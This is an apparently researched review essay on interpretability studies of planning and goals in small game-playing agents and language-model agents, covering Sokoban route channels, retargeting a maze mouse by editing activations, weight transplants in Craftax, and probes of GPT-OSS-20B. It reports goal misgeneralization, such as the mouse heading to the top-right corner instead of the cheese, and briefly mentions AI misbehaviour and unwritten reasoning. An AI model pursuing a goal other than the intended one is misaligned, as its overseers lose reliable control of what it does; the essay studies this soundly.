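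Search in the stricter sense requires comparing the values of several plans. Whether the agent also does this depends on what the strength of an activation represents. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to a value function, an estimate of future reward. It accumulates along a route, falls when the route fails and determines which direction the network selects. But in one experiment, the worse plan had the stronger activation. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The shorter route was better because every step reduces the agent's reward. The network completed both but selected the longer one, which had a stronger activation when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network selected the shorter one.

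Without intervention, the network usually picks short routes, because all routes grow at the same rate and a short one tends to connect first. The weights don't seem to contain a separate comparison of lengths. A route's strength is therefore closer to a measure of how soon and how firmly it connects than of how much reward it would earn. This means partial plans compete, which goes beyond correcting a single plan but doesn't meet the strict definition of search.

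The researchers conclude that the network truly values a valid plan that is close to completion. One could as easily say that it values short routes and finds them with a rough method that works unless somebody inserts partly built routes into its memory. The first description attributes the departure from the training reward to the agent's goal, and the second attributes it to the agent's competence. Both descriptions fit, even though the researchers know the relevant weights in some detail.

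### Parts that would serve another goal

The extension kernels are the best candidates for goal-general machinery. They apply the same weights at every square and encode how boxes move, for example that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, wherever it is supposed to end up. Walls would block a route to any destination, and the competition between directions does not depend on targets either. In the worked example, the route from the box reached the wall, retracted and turned upward before the target had any effect.

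Targets affect the plan mainly where routes begin and end. Kernels that respond to the red squares marking targets start the backward segments, and other kernels and the entity channels stop routes from running past targets. This suggests that the destination is an input to the procedure, as it is for the robot with a destination slot. Targets are in new places on every level, so the agent could hardly have learned a procedure with fixed destinations.

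The division is less clean in the path channels. In their notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe one of the long-term "box right" channels as marking pushes that end on a target, with higher activations closer to the target. A combined channel seems to mark all possible paths to targets. These notes are informal, but they suggest that the usual destination is built into some of the channels that represent routes.

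The range of goals is also narrow. Most of the labelled directions concern pushing boxes, and the agent's own routes largely follow from the boxes' routes. A new goal such as "put the boxes on these other squares" could use nearly all of the procedure. A goal such as "stand on this square" might use the agent-movement channels and their own extension kernels. But the goal "keep every box as far as possible from the others" has no destination from which a backward segment could start, and it is unclear from the account how the network would represent it.

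These are inferences from the weights. The interventions changed routes, obstacles and kernel strengths, but did not move the targets. A direct test would be to write a target into the entity channels at an empty square and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

### How complete the account is

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They note that these seem not to be very useful, but ablating all 37 channels outside the plan still caused a 10.5% drop. The neat picture of an extension kernel is also an average over many kernels. Most of the individual kernels they show for the "box down" channels lack the ideal pattern, though many have a version that is shifted or includes an extra square or two.

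The account does not explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. The agent sometimes carries out part of its plan for one box, turns to another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

The network suited this kind of analysis because it is small and a researcher can lay each channel over the level like a map and look for a match, which is not possible with a language model. Groups that set out to explain language models fully have changed their priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes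 a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but complete accounts proved difficult, and it now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

Part of the reason is urgency, since Lindsey also cites recent misbehaviour by AI systems and reasoning that models no longer write down. Some newer methods do not examine mechanisms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, for example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Such a description might indicate that a model has a plan, but it would not identify the weights that extend or prune that plan.

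Cammarata takes a more optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Its working hypothesis is that researchers misread the evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together, and Cammarata reports that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. The Sokoban network fits this view in one respect, since its plan could be read in single channels that earlier researchers had studied with probes. But understanding a network's parts does not fully explain its behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues labeled 75 of 96 channels in a small network that plays one game, and they still cannot predict when it will leave one box for another.

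## Changing the target inside maze and Craftax agents

None of the Sokoban or chess experiments gave an agent a new target, though doing so is the most direct test of whether an agent's competence is independent of its goal. If someone changes the grid robot's destination slot from E5 to E1 and the robot finds its way around the walls to E1, its route-finding was not tied to E5.

A trained network has no labelled slot for its target. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, an update on one project to find and change the target, describes two problems: finding the parts of the agent that set its search target, and changing their content so that the agent pursues something else. This approach comes from Wentworth's proposal to retarget a general-purpose search. In practice, researchers have changed agents' targets without first establishing that the agents search, which limits what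 the results show about planning.

### A mouse with two destinations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, began this line of work by studying one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and it sees a picture of the whole maze at every step. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

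Before examining the network's internals, Mini and colleagues checked whether this choice was predictable. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased.

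The effect of straight-line distance is odd because these mazes have no loops. Exactly one direct path leads to any square, and a planner that maximised reward would care only about its length. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes one maze where the mouse makes a detour of four squares for cheese on its way to the top right, and another where it ignores cheese two squares from its starting point. The choice of destination seems to depend partly on how the maze looks, which is closer to a heuristic than to weighing up consequences. The mouse might still work out a route once it has chosen a destination.

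### Channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye while moving the cheese, and found 11 in which a patch of positive activations moved with it.

To test whether the mouse uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze, a form of patching they call resampling. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, but activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should redirect it.

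Across 200 mazes, replacements with a different cheese location changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for replacements with the same location. The channels therefore influence the mouse largely through the location of the cheese, but they also seem to carry something else, since the action sometimes changed even when the location didn't. This is clearer in a second measure, which averages the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and includes a comparison with 11 other channels chosen at random.

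| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The percentages are small, probably because most squares are in corridors where only one move makes sense. As expected, changing the cheese's location increased the disruption only for the cheese channels. But more than two thirds of these channels' effect occurred even when the location stayed the same. Mini and colleagues concede that location mattered less than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions in general.

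### Editing one activation

The researchers next set a target by hand. They changed a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5 and let the network finish its computation. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

Changing one number out of 32,768 can do this, but the network would not normally produce a value of +5.5. Channel 55 usually marks the cheese with activations of around 0.6, and the researchers chose +5.5 by trying different sizes on one maze. The resampling test used only activations that the network had produced itself, so it is better evidence about how the network ordinarily works. But when the replacement activations came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

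Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse by combining activations from two inputs. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. This gives a "cheese vector" for that maze:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

Subtracting the vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese in a sample of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. If the vector represented how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese in general, adding it should have made the attraction stronger, and the cheese's position shouldn't have mattered. Subtracting it seems to hide the cheese at one location, and in several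 mazes the mouse behaved just as it did when there was no cheese.

The researchers made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version whose highest reachable point was further up. Adding this vector drew the mouse into the extreme corner, which it often failed to reach on its own, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. In some mazes, the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and both effects appeared. The network kept navigating sensibly even though it had not been trained with such edits.

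### What a score of 0.647 means

To measure retargetability, Mini and colleagues took every open square in a maze as a target in turn, edited the network accordingly, and scored how well the mouse's policy fitted the direct path to that square. They removed the cheese first. The score is the normalised path probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions along the path:

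P_path = ( p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ )^(1/n)

Here n is the number of steps and pᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i. For a three-step path with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.243 and its cube root is 0.62. Taking the root makes paths of different lengths comparable, since a policy that gives every correct action a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9 however long the path is.

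In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. It would be easy to read these as success rates of about two thirds, but they are averages per step. Undoing the root gives the probability that the mouse takes the whole path without a single wrong move:

| Length of path | Score of 0.647 | Score of 0.695 |
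|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 11% | 16% |
| 10 steps | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 20 steps | 0.02% | 0.07% |

On a 20-step path, a score of 0.647 means the mouse follows the whole path with a probability of about 0.0002. To follow it half the time, the mouse would need a score of 0.966.

These figures understate the mouse's chance of reaching the target, because pausing or taking one step back counts as a failure even if the mouse gets there soon afterwards. The score also doesn't show where on the path the mouse fails. A mouse that gives every correct step a probability of 0.647 gets the same score over 20 steps as one that gives 19 of them a probability of 0.99 but almost never takes the right turn at a single fork. The first mouse might eventually wander to the target, while the second reliably goes somewhere else. Counting how often the mouse reached the target within a time limit would distinguish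 the two.

The scores also need a baseline, because the unedited mouse tends to walk from its start at the bottom left to the top right, so any square near that route scores high even without an edit. Mini and colleagues show this in a heatmap but give no average for the unedited network, so we can't tell from the 0.647 figure how much the edit achieved. They also plot the ratio of edited to unedited scores for a similar edit to seven of the channels. The ratio stays above 1 at every distance from the usual route, so that edit made the mouse more likely to reach even squares far from the route.

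Changing the same seven channels made the agent more likely to reach a chosen square, but it was still unlikely to reach squares far from its usual route. The average score fell from about 0.9 for squares on that route to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. Scores were also lower in larger mazes. This pattern would not appear if the agent could find routes to all destinations equally well and the researchers could fully control its destination.

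Putting real cheese on the target square brought the mouse there more reliably than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they did not find. The comparison also shows that some of the edits' failures came from the edits themselves and not from the mouse's ability to navigate.

### A new goal or a false belief

It is debatable whether these edits change the mouse's goal. A commenter on the blog post asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that any motivation must be made up of simpler operations that aren't motivations themselves. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place, and changing where the mouse believes the cheese is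 is one way to change that motivation.

*Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* describes an imaginary agent that simulates possible plans and scores each outcome by how close the agent ends up to a yellow star. Someone could send it to a red gem by changing its information about where the star is, or by making the scoring function measure distance to the gem. The agent might move the same way after either edit, but only the second changes what it values, so an agent with one permanent goal can look retargetable.

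Channel 55 fits the first kind of edit better, and so does the cheese vector, which seems to hide cheese. This matters less for the question of competence, because if a false belief sends the mouse competently to an empty square, its route-finding can still serve a target there. Goals of a different kind, such as avoiding cheese, remain untested.

The commenter's main worry was that editing beliefs might not reliably produce a desired kind of behaviour, such as putting red balls in a blue basket, in an agent clever enough to make complicated plans. The researcher agreed, and didn't think retargeting would be very practical for highly advanced AI. The aim was to learn how training shapes an agent's motivations.

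Training seems to have determined which targets are available. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of these networks with the cheese confined to regions of different sizes. Mini and colleagues found that the two with the smallest regions, one square and 2 by 2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the top right. Tracking the cheese would have helped them little in training, since it hardly moved. *High-level interpretability*, a research agenda on detecting AI systems' objectives, reports that probes located the cheese better in the later layers of a cheese-seeking network than in a network trained to go to the corner or one with random weights. In the cheese-seeking network, probes located a red gem, which did not affect reward, only about as well as in the random network. The experiments were exploratory, but they suggest that the network discards information about objects that were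 never its target, so sending the mouse to the gem would require presenting the gem as cheese.

### The missing route-finder

Mini and colleagues did not identify how the network turns a target into a route. Their 11 channels are an input to that process, and the action probabilities are its output. In the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that extend a path square by square, but nobody in these maze studies found anything comparable.

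*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where several channels have simple meanings, such as "go up" or "go right". These channels point along the path to the cheese when it is in its usual region, but often towards the top right when it is elsewhere. In one sample of mazes with the cheese outside its usual region, the "go right" channel was highly active and the mouse went right 98% of the time, although the cheese lay that way in only 33% of cases.

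In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, setting the "go up" channel to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The channel evidently affects the mouse's movements, and in those mazes it usually steered the mouse the wrong way. But the network has already computed a direction by this layer. The post proposes that many separate components each favour particular actions and that the final layers add up their contributions, which would explain the behaviour without any explicit comparison of routes.

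The edited mouse turns corners to reach its new target in mazes it has never seen, so it can't be following memorised routes. This rules out an equivalent of the robot with 25 tables, but the mouse could still be using heuristics. The maze generator follows rigid rules, such as always making squares with two odd coordinates walls, and a network could learn shortcuts that work only in such mazes. To show planning in Bush and colleagues' sense, someone would have to find partial routes inside the network and show that it corrects them when they don't lead to the target.

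### Choosing among several targets

A mouse with only one kind of target can't be used to study how an agent switches between goals. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a smaller network that plays a maze game called Heist. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks, and then takes a gem.

The same channels responded to every object at different strengths, whereas the researcher had expected separate channels for each object, as in the cheese study. This suggested a crude edit, adding one constant to every activation in a layer. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time.

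The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero as it collects objects. Adding a constant would then make the start of a level resemble a later stage, when the green key comes next. It is less clear why subtracting a constant should favour the red key. Setting activations to zero in three arms of the cross gave a firmer result, because the agent entered the fourth arm every time and zero is within the network's normal range. The agent still avoided the zeroed arms when the researcher shuffled the objects, so the edit controls where the agent goes more directly than which object it pursues.

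These experiments show that one network's navigation can serve several targets, which the cheese study could not show. But the agent had learned to reach all four objects in training, and in a cross-shaped maze it had to do little more than choose an arm, so the experiments don't test whether it could find a difficult route to a new target.

### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

In *Searching for Goals*, Bush, who led one of the Sokoban studies, tried to retarget a more versatile agent, one that plays Craftax. Bush considers retargeting infeasible in Sokoban, presumably because the game offers only one kind of goal. Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which an agent survives, fights monsters, gathers materials and crafts tools, and earns reward for achievements. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so one might expect the game to encourage long-range reasoning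 that can serve many subgoals.

The agent was a transformer with about five million parameters that took in a buffer of past observations. Bush trained it for a billion steps and then trained linear probes to predict, from its activations, which of several possible goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes that received only the raw observation. In Craftax, an agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Bush also used the probes' weights as steering vectors, as in Sokoban, but this did not change the agent's goal.

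Bush concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. As a correction to *High-level interpretability* points out, activations cannot contain more information about an input than the input itself does, so a probe measures only how easily a simple classifier can use that information. If the baseline is already accurate, a probe can do only slightly better, whether or not the agent represents its goal.

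The failure of the steering vectors isn't decisive either. Earlier researchers had struggled to intervene on features they found with linear probes, so *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

Transformers can form linear representations of goals in other settings. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) studied a six-layer transformer that learned from records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The records did not label the subgoals, yet probes could decode them from activations deep in the network. But this network was learning to predict behaviour produced by somebody else's goals, and inferring those goals would help it do so. An agent that simply reacts to its surroundings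 may never need to infer goals.

### Transplanting weights

Bush's other approach worked much better. It assumed that the agent's goals might lie in its weights, in the form of connections that make some actions more attractive than others. The procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the agent for 50 million steps with a different reward, for example only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights.
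2. Rank the weights by how much they changed, and transplant the most-changed ones into the original agent.
3. Measure how much of the new reward the original agent now earns, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

Transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the fine-tuned copy's five million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well as the copy. With 50,000 transplanted weights, the agent crafted torches, built bridges across water or hunted cows, depending on which copy the weights came from.

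These weights are probably too few to contain everything an agent needs to know about finding and killing cows. The original agent could already do this, since Craftax rewards the first kill in each episode, so the transplant probably redirected existing skills. This is evidence that the agent's competence at a task is at least partly separable from how often it pursues that task. However, the number of weights is small partly because the penalty in the first step discouraged changes to more of them.

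Bush interprets the agent as having partly retargetable reflexes tied to particular goals, but no retargetable long-range reasoning. A reflex is an immediate association between a situation and an action, such as approaching coal when it is visible. Fine-tuning on coal may just have strengthened the heuristics for gathering coal. Bush also compared the weights that changed most under different rewards and found sets tied to specific goals. If the agent used a general-purpose search, we would expect a common set that someone could redirect to any goal.

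The post calls these results inconclusive and raises the possibility that the transplanted weights belong to a circuit that evaluates actions against different goals. In that case, the transplant would make one goal count for more. Bush thinks such an evaluation is probably immediate and not based on long-term planning, but the experiments did not test this directly. The increased reward from killing cows could come from a stronger reflex, a heavier weight on one goal, or even a plan whose final step has changed. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a version of the post on the LessWrong forum, describes the work as preliminary.

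To tell these apart, one could pick a target that requires several unrewarded steps first, remove the usual way of completing one of them, and see whether the agent finds another way. An agent with only reflexes should get stuck more often, like the table robot at the new wall.

A transplant is also a less direct test than editing a destination. To insert a goal, Bush had to write a reward function for it and train a copy of the agent on it, so the method can't show that the agent would have been competent at a goal before any training on it. Further training also doesn't cleanly replace one goal with another. Brown and Young found that when a maze agent's second goal shared a feature with its first, such as a colour, the agent came to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have. Bush notes that it is unclear how to apply the method to arbitrary goals, but suggests this may be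 less of a problem for agents built on language models, which may have picked up goals about almost anything from their training text.

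## Telling missing competence from competence that is not used

When the edited mouse failed to reach its new target, either the edit or the mouse's route-finding could have been at fault. Ordinary failures are just as ambiguous. Suppose the grid robot is stuck at B5, walking into the new wall between it and its charger. It may be unable to work out a detour, in which case the competence is missing. Or it may be doing useful computation that its moves don't reflect.

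| What might be happening inside the robot | How a researcher could check |
|---|---|
| Its internal map lacks the wall, and "right" is the best move on that map | Decode the map and compare the robot's moves with the best route on it |
| It ranks "down" above "right" but goes right | Decode the ranking, compare it with the moves, and test whether changing it changes them |
| It settles on "down", and later processing replaces this with "right" | Read out the preferred move after each layer and weaken whatever replaces it |

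### Acting sensibly on a wrong map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for inaccurate maps in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with downloadable weights. They gave it a grid drawn in text, showing the walls, its own position and the goal. At each step, the model wrote some reasoning and then moved one square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. When part of the grid was hidden, the model did badly, and even the stronger GPT-5.1 Thinking walked back into known dead ends. The researchers therefore showed the whole grid, since hiding part of it would have made it hard to tell whether the model was unable to reach the goal or was not pursuing it.

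When the whole grid was visible, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes on activations from the last few tokens before it began to reason. Given these activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square was open or contained a wall, the agent or the goal. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11 by 11 grids, it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

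The linear probe that Arghal and colleagues used adds a contribution from the activations to one from the coordinates, so it cannot use the coordinates to look up a particular square. It was therefore very unlikely to succeed however the model stores the map, and its failure is only weak evidence for their conclusion that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

The decoded maps were blurred. The better probe found at least 83% of goal squares, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls.

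Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on these maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. This share ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. They attribute a substantial share of the failures to inaccurate maps rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

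This is plausible, but 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the errors would count as correct moves on an unrelated map. In an open room, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would count as correct by chance on a map with the goal in the wrong place. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded maps did, with an accuracy of about 87%. The match improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but this also increases the number of moves that count as correct.

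Patching did not show that the model uses the map found by the probe. The researchers took activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved and inserted them into one layer at a time. None of the 456 patches changed the model's action. Patching all layers together did change it, so the action depends on this information, but perhaps not on the single layer the probe reads.

### How written reasoning changes what a probe can read

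Arghal and colleagues also decoded plans. Their decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once, so it could not use early guesses to work out later ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with the activations from before the reasoning. With those, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

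The map also became harder to read after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. The model is ready to act at that point and may have turned information about the grid into a choice of move, so the drop doesn't show that it became less competent.

A follow-up with the same model tries to separate wrong beliefs from a failure to act on beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, analysed 3,194 decisions on a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They decoded a probability for each state the agent might be in, such as being on a certain square with the key. They also estimated how much the agent values each state, g, by inverse reinforcement learning from its own choices. The belief-action gap for a chosen action a is

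R = max over a′ of E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

where E is the average over the decoded probabilities. If the best available move leads to states worth 2.0 on average, and the agent's move to states worth 1.6, the gap is 0.4.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though the decoded beliefs had become less precise. When every probe had identified the state correctly, the gap was still 0.514 without reasoning and 0.288 with it, so inaccurate beliefs don't explain all of the bad moves. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway.

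However, the size of the gap depends on the inferred values, which are rough. They predicted 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the agent's apparent failure to act on its beliefs may therefore come from errors in inferring its values.

### A useless key

Some of GPT-OSS-20B's suboptimal moves do not look like the result of a wrong map. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The effect was weak overall, since fewer than 3% of all moves were suboptimal. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and one passed over a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3%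 of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. That association could act as a heuristic, "keys help, so go to the key", or it could make the key a minor goal in itself. The same question arose about the mouse that collected more keys than it could use. When both routes are equally short, even a perfectly competent agent might take the one with the key, since it adds no steps. But the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% of runs on matching grids without it, so the attraction to the key seems to have done some harm.

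### Ranking the moves correctly and choosing another

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for agents that rank their options correctly and then choose a worse one. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In one test, Grid, the agent moves through a 5 by 5 maze and sees only the four adjacent squares, but its prompt keeps a record of everything seen so far. The agents often got stuck going back and forth between squares. The smaller Qwen model did this in 81.2% of mazes and reached the goal in 12.6%.

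In Grid, the value of a move is

V(s, a) = −d(s_a, goal)

where s_a is the square the move leads to and d is the length of the shortest path from there, on the map the agent has seen so far. Unseen squares count as free, so the value uses no information that the agent lacks. If "right" leads to a square three steps from the goal and "up" to one five steps away, their values are −3 and −5. A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt.

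The other test, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a description. The researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from there 40 times and averaging the reward. They then trained a probe to tell which of two products was the better choice.

| Test and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the policy right | Both wrong |
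|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call this mismatch value-policy dissociation. In Grid, the probe was right and the policy wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, while the policy was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8%. That last figure is low mostly because the probe is rarely wrong. The gap in accuracy is more striking, since the probe found the best move at least 97% of the time and the policy chose it 41% to 64% of the time.

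In WebShop, the policy was right in only about half of the states tested, but the researchers had selected states where its sampled clicks went to at least two different products.

### Why writing a value is harder than reading one

If the policy uses the values that the probe reads, changing them should change the agent's choice. Luo and colleagues first tried the smallest edit to the activations that would raise the probe's reading for one action and lower it for another. This had little effect on the policy at any layer. A larger edit had more effect at some layers, but not consistently.

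One likely reason is that the best way to read a quantity differs from the way the network changes it. Suppose one activation contains the value plus some background signal, and another contains only the background. A probe can recover the value exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first. When the value rises by 1, the first activation rises by 1 and the second does not change. But the smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 adds 0.5 to the first and subtracts 0.5 from the second. If the policy depends only on the first activation, it receives only half of the intended change.

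Their second method, Natural Value Transport, learns from how activations change when values change. It takes many pairs of situations, with value differences Δv and activation differences Δh, and finds the matrix B that minimises

Σ ‖Δh − B Δv‖² + λ‖B‖²

The last term keeps B from becoming too large. To change the values by δv, the researchers add B δv to the activations. In the example above, this would change only the first activation.

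This transformation shifted the models' preferences more consistently than the probe direction did, mainly in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor scrambled versions of the learned relationship reproduced the pattern.

It is less clear that the transformation changes only values. In Grid, the two prompts in each pair differed in whether one square was marked as blocked. The learned edit may therefore make the model represent an obstacle, which would also turn it away from that direction. It was similarly hard to tell whether editing the maze mouse gave it a false belief or a new goal.

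Luo and colleagues also used the two tools together while the agents were acting. The probe chose the better action, and the transformation pushed the model towards it. Success in Grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. Rewards in WebShop rose too. But the researchers also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the board with the valid move the probe rated highest, which may explain part of the improvement in Grid.

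### Whether the probe computes the value

The model might only store the map, leaving the probe to work out the best move. This is a serious possibility in Grid, because another linear probe recovered the whole observed map without error 72% to 80% of the time.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the activations contain more than the positions of the agent and the goal. They trained another probe to predict the distance to the goal from every square and compared it with Manhattan distance, the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. The probe was much more accurate than Manhattan distance on squares where known walls force a detour, so the activations must contain more than the two positions.

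But a linear probe given the raw map could also learn that walls in certain places add to the distance. The stricter control is to train the same kind of probe on the observation itself, as in the Sokoban study. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used this control with language models playing games with hidden information. A linear predictor given the raw game history did nearly as well as the probe on the model's activations at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, a task close to simple counting. But it did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the equilibrium strategy, both of which the probe could read from the activations. In those cases the model had clearly done some of the computation. The detour result makes it likely that the models in Grid do too, but without the same control it's unclear how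 much.

A model may compute a value that plays no role in its choice. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives an example from rhyming couplets. In large models from three families, a probe at the line break could predict the word that would end the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models take the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. Although these two models did not use the information at the line break, they neither lacked a skill nor failed to apply one.

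### Finding the winning move and dropping it

Sandmann and colleagues found that earlier layers of the Leela chess network sometimes favour the right move when the final output does not. They read out the network's preferred move after every layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeping the rescaling steps between layers, and passing the result to the part of the network that scores moves. In a tournament between these partial networks, the readout before the first layer was rated 351, the readout after the fourteenth of the fifteen layers was rated 1670, and the complete network was rated 2268.

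Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the winning move was the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. They found 8,648 such puzzles using nearly the same filters as the original look-ahead experiments. They also required the network to play the rest of the winning line correctly once the first move was made for it.

Most of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network instead chose a quiet move, which neither captures nor gives check. A checkmate ends 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two.

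An intermediate layer might have found the right move by luck, because the partial networks are weak players and a puzzle counts as forgotten if any of them gets it right. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles. Patching the square where the third move lands again had an unusually large effect. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

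They also cut the connection in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move back to the first. They did this in 2,068 puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice after the fourteenth layer. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all of the head's other connections instead. Also cutting the matching connection in a backup head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Look-ahead is therefore present in most forgotten puzzles, and the correct choice has been shown to depend on it in a large minority. In the others, the information may travel by another route, or the network may have reached the correct move by the fourteenth layer without using it.

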